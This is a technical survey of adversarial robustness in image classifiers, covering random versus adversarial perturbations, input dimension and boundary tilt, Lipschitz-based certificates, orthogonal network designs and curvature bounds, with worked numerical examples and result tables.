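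Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, compared attacks and noise image by image. For three datasets, they trained a separate network to distinguish each pair of classes. They moved each correctly classified image along the slope of the loss until the decision flipped, and recorded the change's l2 length. They then tried 2,000 random changes on each image the attack had flipped, with lengths up to a fixed multiple of the attack's. For ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they used two existing networks.

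| Images | Flipped by the attack | Flipped by any of 2,000 random changes, up to 2 times as long | Up to 5 times | Up to 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| German traffic signs | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet (ResNet50) | 94.2% | Not tested | Not tested | 2.5% |
| ImageNet (VGG19) | 97.1% | Not tested | Not tested | 1.4% |

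The random columns give shares of the images that the attack flipped. The first three rows are medians over several pairs of classes. An image counts as flipped if at least one of its 2,000 random changes worked, so the success rate of a single random change is far lower than these figures.

Sutton and colleagues also prove a theorem that explains the difference. Suppose the decision boundary near an input is flat and lies at distance r, and we pick a random point within distance R of the input, where R is at least r. The chance that the point lies across the boundary is at most

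½ × (1 − r²/R²)^(n/2)

where n is the number of entries. For fixed r and R, this bound falls exponentially as n grows. Only about R/√n of a random change's length typically points towards the boundary, so a reasonable chance of crossing requires R to be roughly √n times r, which is 55 times for a CIFAR-10 image with its 3,072 entries.

The theorem explains why most random changes fail, but far more succeed than its bound allows. With R at 10 times r, each try on a CIFAR-10 image should have at most about a one in ten million chance of flipping the decision. At that rate, 2,000 tries per image would flip no more than about one image in 5,000, but they flipped 40.6% of the images. Either the boundaries bend towards the images, or they are closer than the attack indicated, which is possible because the attack tried only one direction per image. Random testing is therefore inefficient on these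 networks, but much less so than a flat boundary at the measured distance would imply.

Random testing works well in a case that Sutton and colleagues consider, where two classes fill the two halves of a ball with no gap between either class and the boundary. In high dimensions, almost all the points in a half-ball lie within a few multiples of 1/√n of its flat face. Their distance to the boundary shrinks as fast as the part of a random change that points towards it, so random changes still flip inputs however large n becomes. Random changes as long as the ball's radius flip about a quarter of the inputs. If a fixed gap separates the classes from the boundary, the chance that a random change flips an input falls towards zero as n grows, although an attack needs only a change slightly longer than the gap.

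Training on noisy images was not a good remedy either. When Sutton and colleagues tried it on CIFAR-10, the networks lost a good deal of accuracy and remained almost as easy to attack. Randomized smoothing, covered in a later section, instead uses noise to build a new classifier with a provable tolerance.

A change chosen from a limited set of directions falls between a random change and the worst possible one. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, studied an attacker who can use only k directions, picked at random from the n available. For a linear classifier and a reasonably large k, the smallest change that flips the decision is very likely to be about √(n/k) times the boundary distance. An attacker limited to 1% of the directions therefore needs a change only about ten times as long as the shortest one possible with all directions available. The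 result extends to non-linear classifiers if their boundaries are flat enough, and it closely matched the deep networks they tested.

Dohmatob and colleagues show that an attacker limited to randomly chosen directions can still flip many of a classifier's decisions. In one of their examples, a linear classifier splits bell-curve data in half. Each input has 10,000 entries and a typical length of 100. An attacker confined to 100 random directions, with changes of length 10, can flip about 68% of the inputs on one side of the boundary.

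### The number of inputs or the tilt of the boundary

Tanay and Griffin (2016) argue in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* that larger images are not easier to attack just because they have more entries, as the formula ε × a × n seems to imply. Their reason is that the score is also a sum over n entries. If an image gains entries of the same kind, the score grows in proportion to n too, so the ratio of ε × a × n to the score stays constant.

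They tested this on linear classifiers that distinguish handwritten 3s from 7s. Enlarging the digits from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 multiplied the number of pixels by 51. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Flipping the decision on 99% of the test digits took changes with an l2 length of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones, which is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases.

They also constructed a task in which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples, even though each image has 10,000 entries. The left half of each image is random noise, and the right half is black for one class and white for the other. The trained classifier ignores the left half and weights all entries in the right half equally. The smallest change that flips its decision turns the whole right half grey, and a person would also hesitate to classify that image.

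Tanay and Griffin argue that the angle of the boundary matters instead. For example, the corner pixels of handwritten digits are almost always black, so a classifier can give them large weights without changing its decisions on ordinary digits. Someone who brightens the corners slightly can then change the score a lot. Such weights tilt the boundary towards the data. They increase the l2 norm of the weights without widening the gap between the classes' scores, so the l2 boundary distance shrinks.

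In *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (Tanay and Griffin, 2018), they derive a formula for the tilt. For two classes of equal size, the average distance from the training images to a linear boundary, counting misclassified images as negative, is

½ × D × cos θ

where D is the distance between the average images of the two classes and θ is the angle between the list of weights and the line joining those averages. If D is 10, the average distance is 5 with no tilt, 2.5 at 60 degrees and 0.09 at 89 degrees. The tilt may barely affect accuracy. In an example from the 2016 paper, the data vary a million times less in one direction than in another, as measured by variance. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the decision for only 0.2% of the data.

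A boundary tilts when training fits it to a few noisy examples. L2 regularization, a penalty on large weights, limits this tilt. Tanay and Griffin trained linear classifiers on every pair of digits at 81 penalty strengths. Weak penalties gave the fewest training errors but put the boundary close to the data, while strong ones gave more training errors and put it farther away. Intermediate penalties gave the fewest errors on new digits, so the most accurate classifier was not the one whose boundary was farthest from the data. Tanay and Griffin acknowledge that a neural network's boundary isn't flat, so no single angle describes its tilt.

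Goodfellow and colleagues assume the gap stays the same as entries are added, whereas Tanay and Griffin assume it grows. Which assumption is right depends on the signs of the terms in the score. If most terms have the same sign, as when the weights resemble an average 3 minus an average 7, the gap grows in proportion to n and each entry must move as far as before. If the terms mostly cancel, the gap grows only in proportion to √n, and the shift needed per entry shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

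Untrained networks, whose weights are random, behave in the second way. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that, for many standard designs, vulnerability before training grows with the square root of the number of entries. Training can change this. The paper's experiments suggest that penalising errors on attacked images stops the trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability from depending on image size.

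The most systematic test on trained networks is *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, June 2026). It used photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food and pictures from ten AI image generators, with each image shrunk to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels square. For every dataset and resolution, the team trained four network designs under four regimes, three of which included a defence, making 192 networks in all. They then searched for the smallest change to each correctly classified image that would flip the network's decision.

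They measured a change by its mean squared error, the average of the squared alterations. From the lowest resolution to the highest, the error needed to flip 90% of the images fell by a factor of about 6 for food and more than 20 for generated pictures, using the most robust network at each resolution. But mean squared error is the squared l2 length divided by the number of entries, and the number of entries rose by a factor of 39. Converting their figures to l2 length gives a different result.

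| Images | Fall in mean squared error | Fall in typical alteration per entry | Rise in l2 length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 5.6 times | 2.4 times | 2.6 times |
| Vegetable seeds | 15 times | 3.9 times | 1.6 times |
| AI-generated pictures | More than 20 times | Nearly 5 times | 1.3 times |

Larger images needed less change per pixel to flip, but the total change had a greater l2 length. If the change needed per pixel had not depended on resolution, as in the test with enlarged digits, the l2 length would have risen by a factor of 6.25. If the boundary had stayed at the same l2 distance, the mean squared error would have fallen by a factor of 39. The results for all three datasets lie between these two cases.

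These results don't rule out the tilting account. Tanay and Griffin enlarged small digits, which added no detail, whereas the 2026 study started from detailed images. Higher resolution may have added many directions in which natural images hardly vary, and a boundary can tilt in those directions without losing accuracy. This is a conjecture, because the study did not measure tilt.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also examined a more general theory that high-dimensional geometry makes adversarial examples inevitable. Its theorems assume that each class spreads fairly evenly over the space of possible images, which would put almost every image near the edge of its class's region. They estimated the volume that each class occupies and found that it shrinks at least exponentially as the number of entries grows. With these estimates, the theorem's lower bound on the chance of an adversarial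 example is negative, so it guarantees nothing. They leave open whether the effect of resolution comes from geometry, the distribution of real images or the design of the networks.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, look for the cause of adversarial examples in the regions that networks assign to each class. They generated images that a standard CIFAR-10 network placed in a given class with more than 90% confidence. These images varied substantially in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, while real images of a class varied in only about 10 to 20. A region that extends in almost every direction is likely to pass close to any image, including images of other classes. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions withstood attacks better, and their regions lay farther from images. This correlation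 doesn't establish that reducing the regions' dimension would make a network more robust.

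## A tolerance from the model's steepest possible slope

The m/c rule needs a limit on how much one change can move the score, whatever changes came before it. For a linear score, the weights give that limit. A neural network's slope varies from place to place, so the limit comes from its steepest slope anywhere rather than its slope at the input. This steepest slope is called the Lipschitz constant, L. More exactly, L is the smallest number for which the scores of any two inputs differ by at most L times the distance between them.

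### From a slope limit to a certificate

Suppose a two-class classifier's score is m away from the decision threshold, and the score's steepest possible slope is L. Changing the input by a distance d moves the score by at most L × d, so any change shorter than m/L leaves the decision the same. The distance is measured from the original input to the final one, so the route and the number of steps between them don't matter. Distances here are l2 lengths unless stated otherwise.

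For a linear score, L is the length of the weight vector, and m/L is the exact distance to the boundary. For a non-linear score, no change smaller than m/L can flip the decision, but the boundary may be much farther away, because the steepest slope may occur somewhere else or point in another direction. Limits on curvature, covered in the next section, can sometimes bring the guaranteed tolerance closer to the true distance.

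With several classes, L usually limits how far the whole list of logits can move, so the √2 inequality gives a certificate of m/(√2 × L). In *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) prove the corresponding certificate for every lp norm from l1 to l-infinity, with that norm's constant in place of √2.

As with linear logits, we can instead divide the winner's lead over each rival by that lead's own slope limit and take the smallest result. This certificate is never smaller than the general formula's, because no lead can have a slope above √2 × L. With a gap of 3 and an L of 2, the general formula gives 1.06. If the lead over the runner-up has a slope limit of 2.5 and every other lead is at least 4, the certificate rises to 1.2.

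### Fifteen steps or 225

If a two-class classifier has a gap of 3 and an L of 2, its certificate is 3/2 = 1.5. If each change to the input is a step of length 0.1, one step moves the score by at most 0.2, so a flip takes at least 15 steps by the m/c rule.

Fifteen steps cover a distance of 1.5 only if they all go in the same direction. If each step alters a different feature, the steps are perpendicular, and by Pythagoras' theorem n of them cover a distance of

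√(n × 0.1²) = 0.1 × √n

This reaches 1.5 only when √n reaches 15, so a flip takes at least 225 steps. In general, if each step has length r, a flip takes at least m/(L × r) steps when they all go in the same direction, or (m/(L × r))² steps when they are perpendicular to each other, with each result rounded up.

The bound of 225 is the best that m and L alone can give, because a linear model attains it. One such model has 225 features, each with a weight of 2/15, or about 0.133. Its weight vector has length √225 × 2/15 = 2, as required. Each step moves the score by about 0.0133, so 225 steps move it by exactly 3. A model whose only nonzero weight is 2 attains the bound of 15.

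The difference arises because L limits the weights jointly. Their squares can add up to at most 4, so a model that responds strongly to one feature must respond weakly to the rest. The square root does not come from random changes cancelling out, because all 225 steps push towards the threshold.

A non-linear score can reach the same limit even though each step has less effect than the last. If the score falls by twice the distance from the starting input, the first step lowers it by 0.2, the second by 0.083 and the 225th by 0.007, but the total is again 3. Dividing the gap of 3 by the first step's effect would suggest 15 steps instead of 225.

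The higher count applies only if the steps are very close to perpendicular. If every pair of steps meets at about 84 degrees instead of 90 (a cosine of 0.1), 44 steps can be enough.

The count also depends on the norm in which L equals 2:

| Norm for L | What L limits in a linear model | Fewest steps on one feature | Fewest steps on different features |
|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | The largest weight | 15 | 15 |
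| l2 | The length of the list of weights | 15 | 225 |
| l-infinity | The sum of the weights' sizes | 15 | No number is enough |

In the last row, changing any number of features by 0.1 each is still a change of l-infinity size 0.1, so it moves the score by at most 0.2. Even under l2, an input may have too few features for small changes to flip the decision. With 200 features that can each move by up to 0.1, the largest possible change has l2 size 1.41, which is less than 1.5.

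### Multiplying the layers' constants

A network's L is its steepest slope over all possible inputs. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Scaman and Virmaux, 2018) proves that computing L exactly is NP-hard even for a two-layer network, so analysts look for an upper bound. Overestimating L makes the certificate smaller than necessary, but still valid.

The bound on L that takes the least compute comes from treating each layer separately. A layer's constant is the most it can stretch the distance between two inputs. For a linear layer, this is the largest singular value of its weight matrix. Most activation functions, the simple non-linear operations between linear layers, have a constant of 1 or less. One example is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives an upper bound on L, because if one layer can stretch distances at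 most threefold and the next at most twofold, together they can stretch them at most sixfold.

The product of the layers' constants is usually far too large because successive layers rarely stretch the same direction. Suppose the first layer multiplies one feature by 3 and another by 0.5, and the second layer multiplies the first feature by 0.5 and the other by 3. Each layer has a constant of 3, so the product is 9. But the two layers together multiply both features by 1.5, so the true constant is 1.5. With two classes and a gap of 3, the product gives a certificate of 0.33, while the true constant would give 2.

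Scaman and Virmaux work out how large the error could be in an idealised case. They assume that each linear layer stretches one direction much more than any other, and that these directions are random and independent from layer to layer. Each activation layer can then only partly align the steepest directions of the linear layers on either side, so the product is too large by a factor of about π for each activation layer. With five linear layers and four activation layers between them, it is about 100 times too large. They note that the layers of real networks are not independent, so the error in practice may be smaller.

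Many modern networks also add a block's input to its output, which helps with training. Luo and colleagues explain that the constant of such a block is at most 1 plus the constant of the operations inside it. If those operations have a constant of 1, each block doubles the bound, so fifty blocks give a bound of 2⁵⁰, about 10¹⁵.

The product doesn't exist for some networks. Transformers, the design behind language models, use attention layers, which multiply parts of the input by each other. The slope of these layers grows with the size of the input, so no single L covers every input. Bounds exist for inputs of limited size, but they grow with the sequence length. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates comparable to those of convolutional networks, the older standard design for images.

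### Tighter bounds and local estimates

Better bounds take account of how the layers interact. The product bound assumes only that each activation function has a constant of 1, which allows slopes anywhere from -1 to 1, but ReLU's slope is always between 0 and 1. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) uses this narrower range to turn the search for a bound into a semidefinite program, a kind of optimisation problem over matrices. This method, LipSDP, gives much tighter bounds but is too slow for very large networks. Syed and Hu (2025), in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, derive formulas that compute a bound one layer at a time, without solving a semidefinite program. Their bounds are looser than LipSDP's but tighter than earlier bounds of the same kind.

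Another option is to bound the slope only near the input. The Fast-Lip method identifies which of a network's ReLU units must stay on, or stay off, for every input within a chosen distance. Only the remaining units can change the slope there, so the bound is usually smaller than a global one. But the bound may not hold beyond the chosen distance, so the certificate can't exceed that distance. If the gap is 3 and the slope is at most 2 within a distance of 1, dividing the gap by the slope gives 1.5, but the certificate is only 1.

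Measuring the slope at a sample of nearby points is easier still. CLEVER does this and uses extreme value statistics to estimate the steepest slope between them. Luo and colleagues point out that the result is not a certificate. The sample may miss a steep spot, and an L that is too small makes the tolerance too large.

The same error can occur in a layer product. Programs often find a matrix's largest singular value by repeatedly applying the matrix to a trial vector. Brau and colleagues warn that this method approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives an L that is too small. Gram iteration instead approaches it from above.

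In *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) regard numerical global bounds for standard pretrained networks as vacuous. They instead use L to detect attacked inputs. If an attacker has flipped a decision with a change of size at most ε, the altered input is within ε of the boundary, so its gap is at most √2 × L × ε. A detector that rejects every input with a gap this small catches every such attack, provided L is valid.

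On VGG16, an ordinary network for CIFAR-10 photographs, Zhang and colleagues had to replace L with local estimates. Their detectors rejected every attacked image in the main tests, but Zhang and colleagues could guarantee rejection for only 62% to 82% of those images. Rejecting images with small gaps also rejects many unaltered ones. With ε at 0.5, one detector wrongly rejected 93.6% of unaltered images. Training the network on attacked images cut this to 32.2%.

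### Why a large gap is not enough

Converting a gap into a distance requires L. In the comparison mentioned earlier, Brau and colleagues compared an ordinary network with one built for stability on a single CIFAR-10 image. The ordinary network, a ResNet-56, has a gap of 10.2, but a change of length 0.07 closes it. The second network, built to have an L of 1, has a certificate of about 0.24, which corresponds to a gap of only 0.34.

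The ResNet's gap is 30 times as large, yet its boundary distance is less than a third of the other network's. The true difference may be greater, since 0.07 is an upper limit on the ResNet's boundary distance and 0.24 is a lower limit on the other's. The ResNet's gap falls by 10.2 over a distance of 0.07, so its slope must be at least 146 somewhere along the way.

### Building networks with L = 1

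Researchers can design layers so that the layer product is accurate, mainly by using orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without changing any distances. Every direction is then equally steep, so it doesn't matter whether the steepest directions of successive layers line up. *LiST* (2026) notes that certified defences have traditionally fixed L at 1, but this value is only a convention, since the scale of the logits is arbitrary.

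Ordinary training would soon make the matrices non-orthogonal. A penalty on non-orthogonality can limit this, but it leaves the matrices only approximately orthogonal, so L may exceed 1. Alternatively, a formula can turn any set of trainable numbers into an orthogonal matrix. The training procedure can also move directly from one orthogonal matrix to another.

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) take this last approach, which let them train networks with up to 2 billion parameters. They also had to replace several standard components. ReLU discards all differences between negative numbers, so LipNeXt takes the absolute value of some numbers and leaves the rest unchanged. Standard image networks mix neighbouring pixels with convolutions, which are weighted sums over small patches. The paper proves that a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only if it only shifts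 the image, with or without reversing its sign. The proof assumes that pixels pushed off one edge reappear at the opposite one. LipNeXt therefore shifts some of its channels by one position in each direction and uses orthogonal matrices to mix the channels.

Hu and colleagues train in 16-bit arithmetic, so the constant is exactly 1 only if we ignore rounding, which a later section covers.

### Training for large gaps

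Fixing L at 1 makes a network easy to certify, but the certified tolerances can still be close to zero. Brau and colleagues stress that training must also enlarge the gaps between the top two logits. An ordinary network can do this by scaling up its logits, but that raises L just as much, so the tolerance doesn't grow. When L is fixed, training has to move the decision boundary away from the training examples.

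Certifying a distance of ε requires the correct class to lead by more than √2 × ε, which is 0.2 for an ε of 36/255 (0.14) and 1.41 for an ε of 1. One common training method subtracts the required lead from the correct class's logit, so an image classified correctly by too small a lead still produces a substantial loss.

Some methods avoid unnecessary effort. EMMA, the method behind LipNeXt, adjusts the required lead based on the closest rival class. BRONet, an earlier network with an L of 1, reduces the incentive to enlarge gaps already well above the target.

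### What the certificates achieve

Researchers report both clean accuracy and certified accuracy for these networks. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share that it classifies correctly with a certificate of at least that radius. *LiST* explains that the true share of images the network would still classify correctly after any change of that size lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under attack.

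Hu and colleagues tested LipNeXt on four collections of photographs: CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes; CIFAR-100, which has 100; ImageNet; and Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. For some networks, they added AI-generated images to the training set.

| Test images | Generated training images | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
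|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | No | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Yes | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | No | 256 million | 57.4% | 44.1% | 31.9% | 22.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Yes | 512 million | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | No | 256 million | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% |

A radius of 36/255 covers a shift of 36 brightness steps in one entry of the image or, by the rule for perpendicular steps, a shift of one step in each of 36², or 1,296, entries. Shifting all 3,072 entries of a CIFAR image by one step is a change of length about 55/255, which the certificates at 72/255 cover but those at 36/255 do not.

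For the full ImageNet collection, the paper reports separate networks for two radii:

| Network | Parameters | Radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet, with generated images | 86 million | 36/255 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LiResNet | 51 million | 1 | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

At the larger radius, LipNeXt improved certified accuracy by 8.2 percentage points over LiResNet, an earlier network of the same kind. At the smaller radius, it was only half a point ahead of the best BRONet, despite having 23 times as many parameters. The comparison is not quite even, because that BRONet also trained on generated images. Without them, its certified accuracy was 37.6%.

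A radius of 1 is still small for a large image. Shifting every entry of a 224 by 224 pixel colour image by one brightness step is a change of length 1.52, so a certificate of radius 1 doesn't cover it.

### The cost in accuracy

In the two LipNeXt results on ImageNet, training for a guaranteed radius of 1 instead of 36/255 lowered clean accuracy from 57% to 41%. Both figures are well below the 80% that ordinary networks have exceeded since the late 2010s.

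The same trade-off between designs appears on CIFAR-10. Among networks trained without generated images, the earlier AOL network has the highest certified accuracy at 108/255. It reaches 49.0%, compared with 43.3% for the LipNeXt network with 256 million parameters. But AOL's clean accuracy is only 71.6%, compared with LipNeXt's 85.0%.

In principle, fixing L at 1 doesn't rule out any decision boundary. Brau and colleagues point out that the distance to a boundary is a function whose slope never exceeds 1. A network could use this distance as its score, positive on one side of the boundary and negative on the other, and its certificates would then equal the true boundary distances. It is hard to find a boundary that classifies new images correctly and also stays far from them. If two images from different classes are less than twice a given radius apart, no classifier can classify both correctly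 and certify both at that radius.

Larger networks help, but not always. On a version of ImageNet with 400 classes, making LipNeXt's layers four times as wide raised clean accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7% and certified accuracy at a radius of 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Adding layers beyond 64 did not improve certified accuracy further. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, going from 64 million to 256 million parameters raised clean accuracy by 3.5 percentage points but lowered certified accuracy at a radius of 108/255 by 2.6 points. Hu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on a small dataset, which is why they added the generated images. More data also has diminishing returns. Brau and colleagues cite a CIFAR-10 experiment in which each doubling of the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy.

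## When effects do not add: curvature and interactions

The certificate m/L assumes that the score could move at its steepest possible slope from the first step. The linear estimate is simpler and assumes that the slope at the input holds all the way to the threshold. It is the gap divided by that slope, so a gap of 3 and a slope of 1 give a distance of 3.

If the score is linear, the linear estimate is exactly the boundary distance. Otherwise, the slope changes along the way, which is called curvature, and the estimate can be too large or too small. It is a certificate only if we also have a limit on how fast the slope can change.

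### Where a flip is impossible and where it is certain

Suppose a two-class classifier's score is m away from the threshold and has slope a at the input, in the direction of fastest change. Suppose also that the slope changes by at most K (the curvature bound) per unit of distance, wherever the input moves.

After a distance t in any direction, the slope is at most a + K × t. Adding up these slopes over a distance d shows that the score moves by at most a × d + ½ × K × d². No flip is possible until this total reaches m, which happens at a distance of

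(√(a² + 2Km) − a) / K

To find where a flip becomes certain, move the input in a straight line in the direction of the slope. The slope along this line is at least a − K × t, so the score moves by at least a × d − ½ × K × d². This reaches m at a distance of

(a − √(a² − 2Km)) / K

Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, prove both formulas for every lp norm from l1 to l-infinity, measuring the slope in the dual norm. With several classes, they again take the smallest result over all rival classes. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018) derived upper and lower limits by assuming that the training loss is quadratic near the input, an assumption that a curvature bound makes unnecessary.

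With a gap of 3, a slope of 1 and a K of 0.1, the formulas give 2.65 and 3.68. No change shorter than 2.65 flips the decision. A change of 3.68 along the slope does flip it, although other changes of that size may not. Entesari and colleagues call the larger figure an attack certificate because it proves that an attack exists without running the classifier on the altered input.

The second formula has no solution if 2Km is larger than a². If K is 1, the slope could fall from 1 to 0 within a distance of 1, and the score might move only 0.5 of the required 3 over that distance. We therefore can't guarantee a flip at any distance from a, K and m alone, though they still give a certificate of 1.65.

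| Curvature bound K | Linear estimate | No flip below | Flip certain at | Certificate from a slope limit L of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | 2.65 | 3.68 | 1.5 |
| 0.15 | 3 | 2.52 | 4.56 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.65 | No distance | 1.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.30 | No distance | 1.5 |

The last column repeats the earlier example in which L was 2. Whether K or L gives the larger certificate depends on the distance. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification*, show that K limits the score's movement more tightly than L does for changes of size up to 2(L − a)/K, which is 20 in the first row and 1 in the last. Both limits are valid, so they use the tighter one.

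They add a further level, which uses the curvature at the input and a limit on how fast the curvature can change. Suppose K is 1, but the curvature at the input is at most 0.1 in any direction and changes by at most 0.1 per unit of distance. The score then moves by at most d + 0.05d² + 0.017d³, which raises the certificate from 1.65 to 2.45. Entesari and Fazlyab tested this on a small network that steers a simulated drone. Their program splits the set of possible inputs into pieces until its bounds are tight enough, and the extra level cut the number of pieces from 908,000 to about 120,000. At a stricter tolerance, it still cut the number by almost three quarters but saved little time.

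Without such extra information, nobody can narrow the interval from 2.65 to 3.68. If t is the distance along the slope, the scores 3 − t − 0.05t² and 3 − t + 0.05t² both start with a gap of 3, a slope of 1 and a curvature of 0.1, but the first reaches zero at 2.65 and the second at 3.68. Yueksel (2026), in *The Signed Geometry of One-Shot Recourse*, uses such pairs to prove that any rule based only on the gap and the slope must stop short of the boundary for one score or overshoot it for the other.

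### Bounding a network's curvature

A linear layer has no curvature, so a network's curvature comes from its activation functions. Entesari and colleagues bound it one layer at a time. If one layer has slope limit L₁ and curvature bound K₁, and the next has L₂ and K₂, the curvature of the two together is at most

K₁ × L₂ + K₂ × L₁²

The square makes this bound grow quickly with depth. If every layer has a slope limit of 3 and a curvature bound of 1, the bound is 12 for two layers, 117 for three and 1,080 for four. If every slope limit is 1, as in the networks built for stability, the bound is the sum of the layers' curvature bounds.

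Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, measured how network depth affects certificates for handwritten digits. Their networks used the sigmoid, a smooth activation function that levels off at 0 and 1.

| Layers | Average certificate, ordinary training | Average certificate, training with a curvature penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.485 | 0.847 |
| 3 | 0.069 | 1.078 |
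| 4 | 0.005 | 1.053 |

The penalty reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. For some images, Singla and Feizi could find a point on the decision boundary and prove that it was the nearest to the image. With a stronger penalty, this worked for 44% of images on a two-layer network and 20% on a four-layer one, compared with 2% and almost none without a penalty.

Curvature bounds for larger models can be very loose. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) computes one for a real pretrained model, to limit how far the combined effect of removing weights from different layers can differ from the sum of the separate effects. The bound is 650 to 2,400 times the largest curvature found by sampling. But a certificate shrinks no faster than 1/√K as the curvature bound K grows, so overestimating K a thousandfold makes the certificate at most 32 times too small.

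On CIFAR-10, Entesari and colleagues trained a six-layer network with a curvature penalty. It classified 56.2% of the test images correctly, and 47.2% correctly with a certified radius of at least 36/255. Their second formula proved that 645 of the 10,000 images could be flipped within that radius, so at most 49.7% would stay correct under every such change. An ordinary attack lowered this upper limit to 48.5%. The range from 47.2% to 48.5% is narrow, but the network isn't very accurate, and LipNeXt later certified 73.2% of the images at the same radius.

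Low curvature alone does not guarantee that a small change will have little effect, because the slope also matters. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (2026) examines a published formula that derives a safe radius from how flat the training loss is. In one example, the formula gives a radius of 0.0299, within which the loss should rise by no more than 0.0001, but a change of size 0.01 raises it by 0.0023. Over a short distance d, the slope contributes in proportion to d and the curvature only in proportion to d², so a formula that ignores the slope fails even for small changes.

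### One index for the error

The curvature bound covers the worst case. If we know the actual curvature along a line, we can correct the linear estimate by treating the score as quadratic. Hait (2026), in *Is the Linear Threshold Good Enough?*, shows that the size of this correction depends on a single index:

u = 2 × gap × curvature / slope²

The curvature counts as positive here if the slope flattens on the way to the threshold, and negative if it steepens. The corrected distance is the linear estimate multiplied by

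2 / (1 + √(1 − u))

In the example with K = 0.1, u can range from −0.6 to 0.6. The factor then lies between 0.88 and 1.23, which gives the same interval, 2.65 to 3.68.

| Index u | Corrected distance as a multiple of the linear estimate |
|---|---|
| −99 | 0.18 |
| −8 | 0.50 |
| −0.44 | 0.91 |
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.33 | 1.10 |
| 0.75 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 2 |
| Above 1 | No crossing |

When the slope flattens, the linear estimate puts the crossing too near, by a factor of at most two. At that limit the score just touches the threshold, and with any more curvature it turns back before reaching it. When the slope steepens, the linear estimate puts the crossing too far away, by a factor with no upper limit.

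The index u divides by the square of the slope, so halving the slope quadruples u. Even weak curvature can therefore make the estimate badly wrong where the score is nearly flat, although strong curvature does little harm where the score is steep.

Hait's example is a model of the probability that a dose d of some substance causes an adverse reaction:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(3 − 0.8d))

The probability is 0.047 at a dose of zero, and we want the dose at which it reaches 0.10. The gap is 0.0526, the slope is 0.0361 and the curvature has size 0.0262. The slope steepens as the dose rises, so u is negative, at −2.1. The linear estimate of the dose is 1.455, and correcting for curvature lowers it to 1.053. The true value is 1.0035, so a regulator who relied on the linear estimate would set the limit 45% too high.

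In log-odds, the same model is the straight line 0.8d − 3. The gap is 0.803, the slope is 0.8, and the linear estimate is exact. The error therefore depends on the scale of the score as well as on the decision boundary. Yueksel tested classifiers of criminal reoffending, credit and income, stretching some parts of the scale more than others without changing any decision. Depending on the scale, a step of the length given by the linear estimate moved anywhere from none to all of the inputs across the boundary.

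The decision boundary has its own curvature, which doesn't depend on the scale. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) measures this curvature and counts it as positive where the boundary bows towards the input. The boundary's curvature can't replace the score's curvature in Hait's index.

The corrected distance is still an approximation. If the curvature changes by at most T per unit of distance, Hait shows that the error in a corrected distance d is at most about

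T × d³ / (6 × slope × √(1 − u))

In the dose example, T is 0.0213 and the formula gives 0.065, while the actual error is 0.050. The formula gives only the leading part of the bound, and the full theorem guarantees a crossing within 0.09 of 1.053. As u approaches 1, the bound grows without limit, because a tiny error in the curvature then determines whether the score reaches the threshold at all.

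Hait's formula applies to movement along a fixed line. It doesn't always describe the nearest crossing across all directions, because the line along the slope may miss the boundary. Hait constructed a quadratic example in which the nearest crossing is 2.275 times as far away as the linear estimate, beyond the limit of two.

### The linear estimate on trained classifiers

Yueksel tested whether the linear estimate can tell people rejected by a classifier how much to change to be accepted. The simplest advice is to move along the slope by the estimated amount. In the main experiment, which used 80 small, smooth networks trained on four datasets, this advice was sufficient for 77% of rejected cases on average, but results varied widely. In a separate comparison of networks with ordinary training, it worked for all rejected cases on German credit data, 74% on reoffending data and 0.3% on income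 data.

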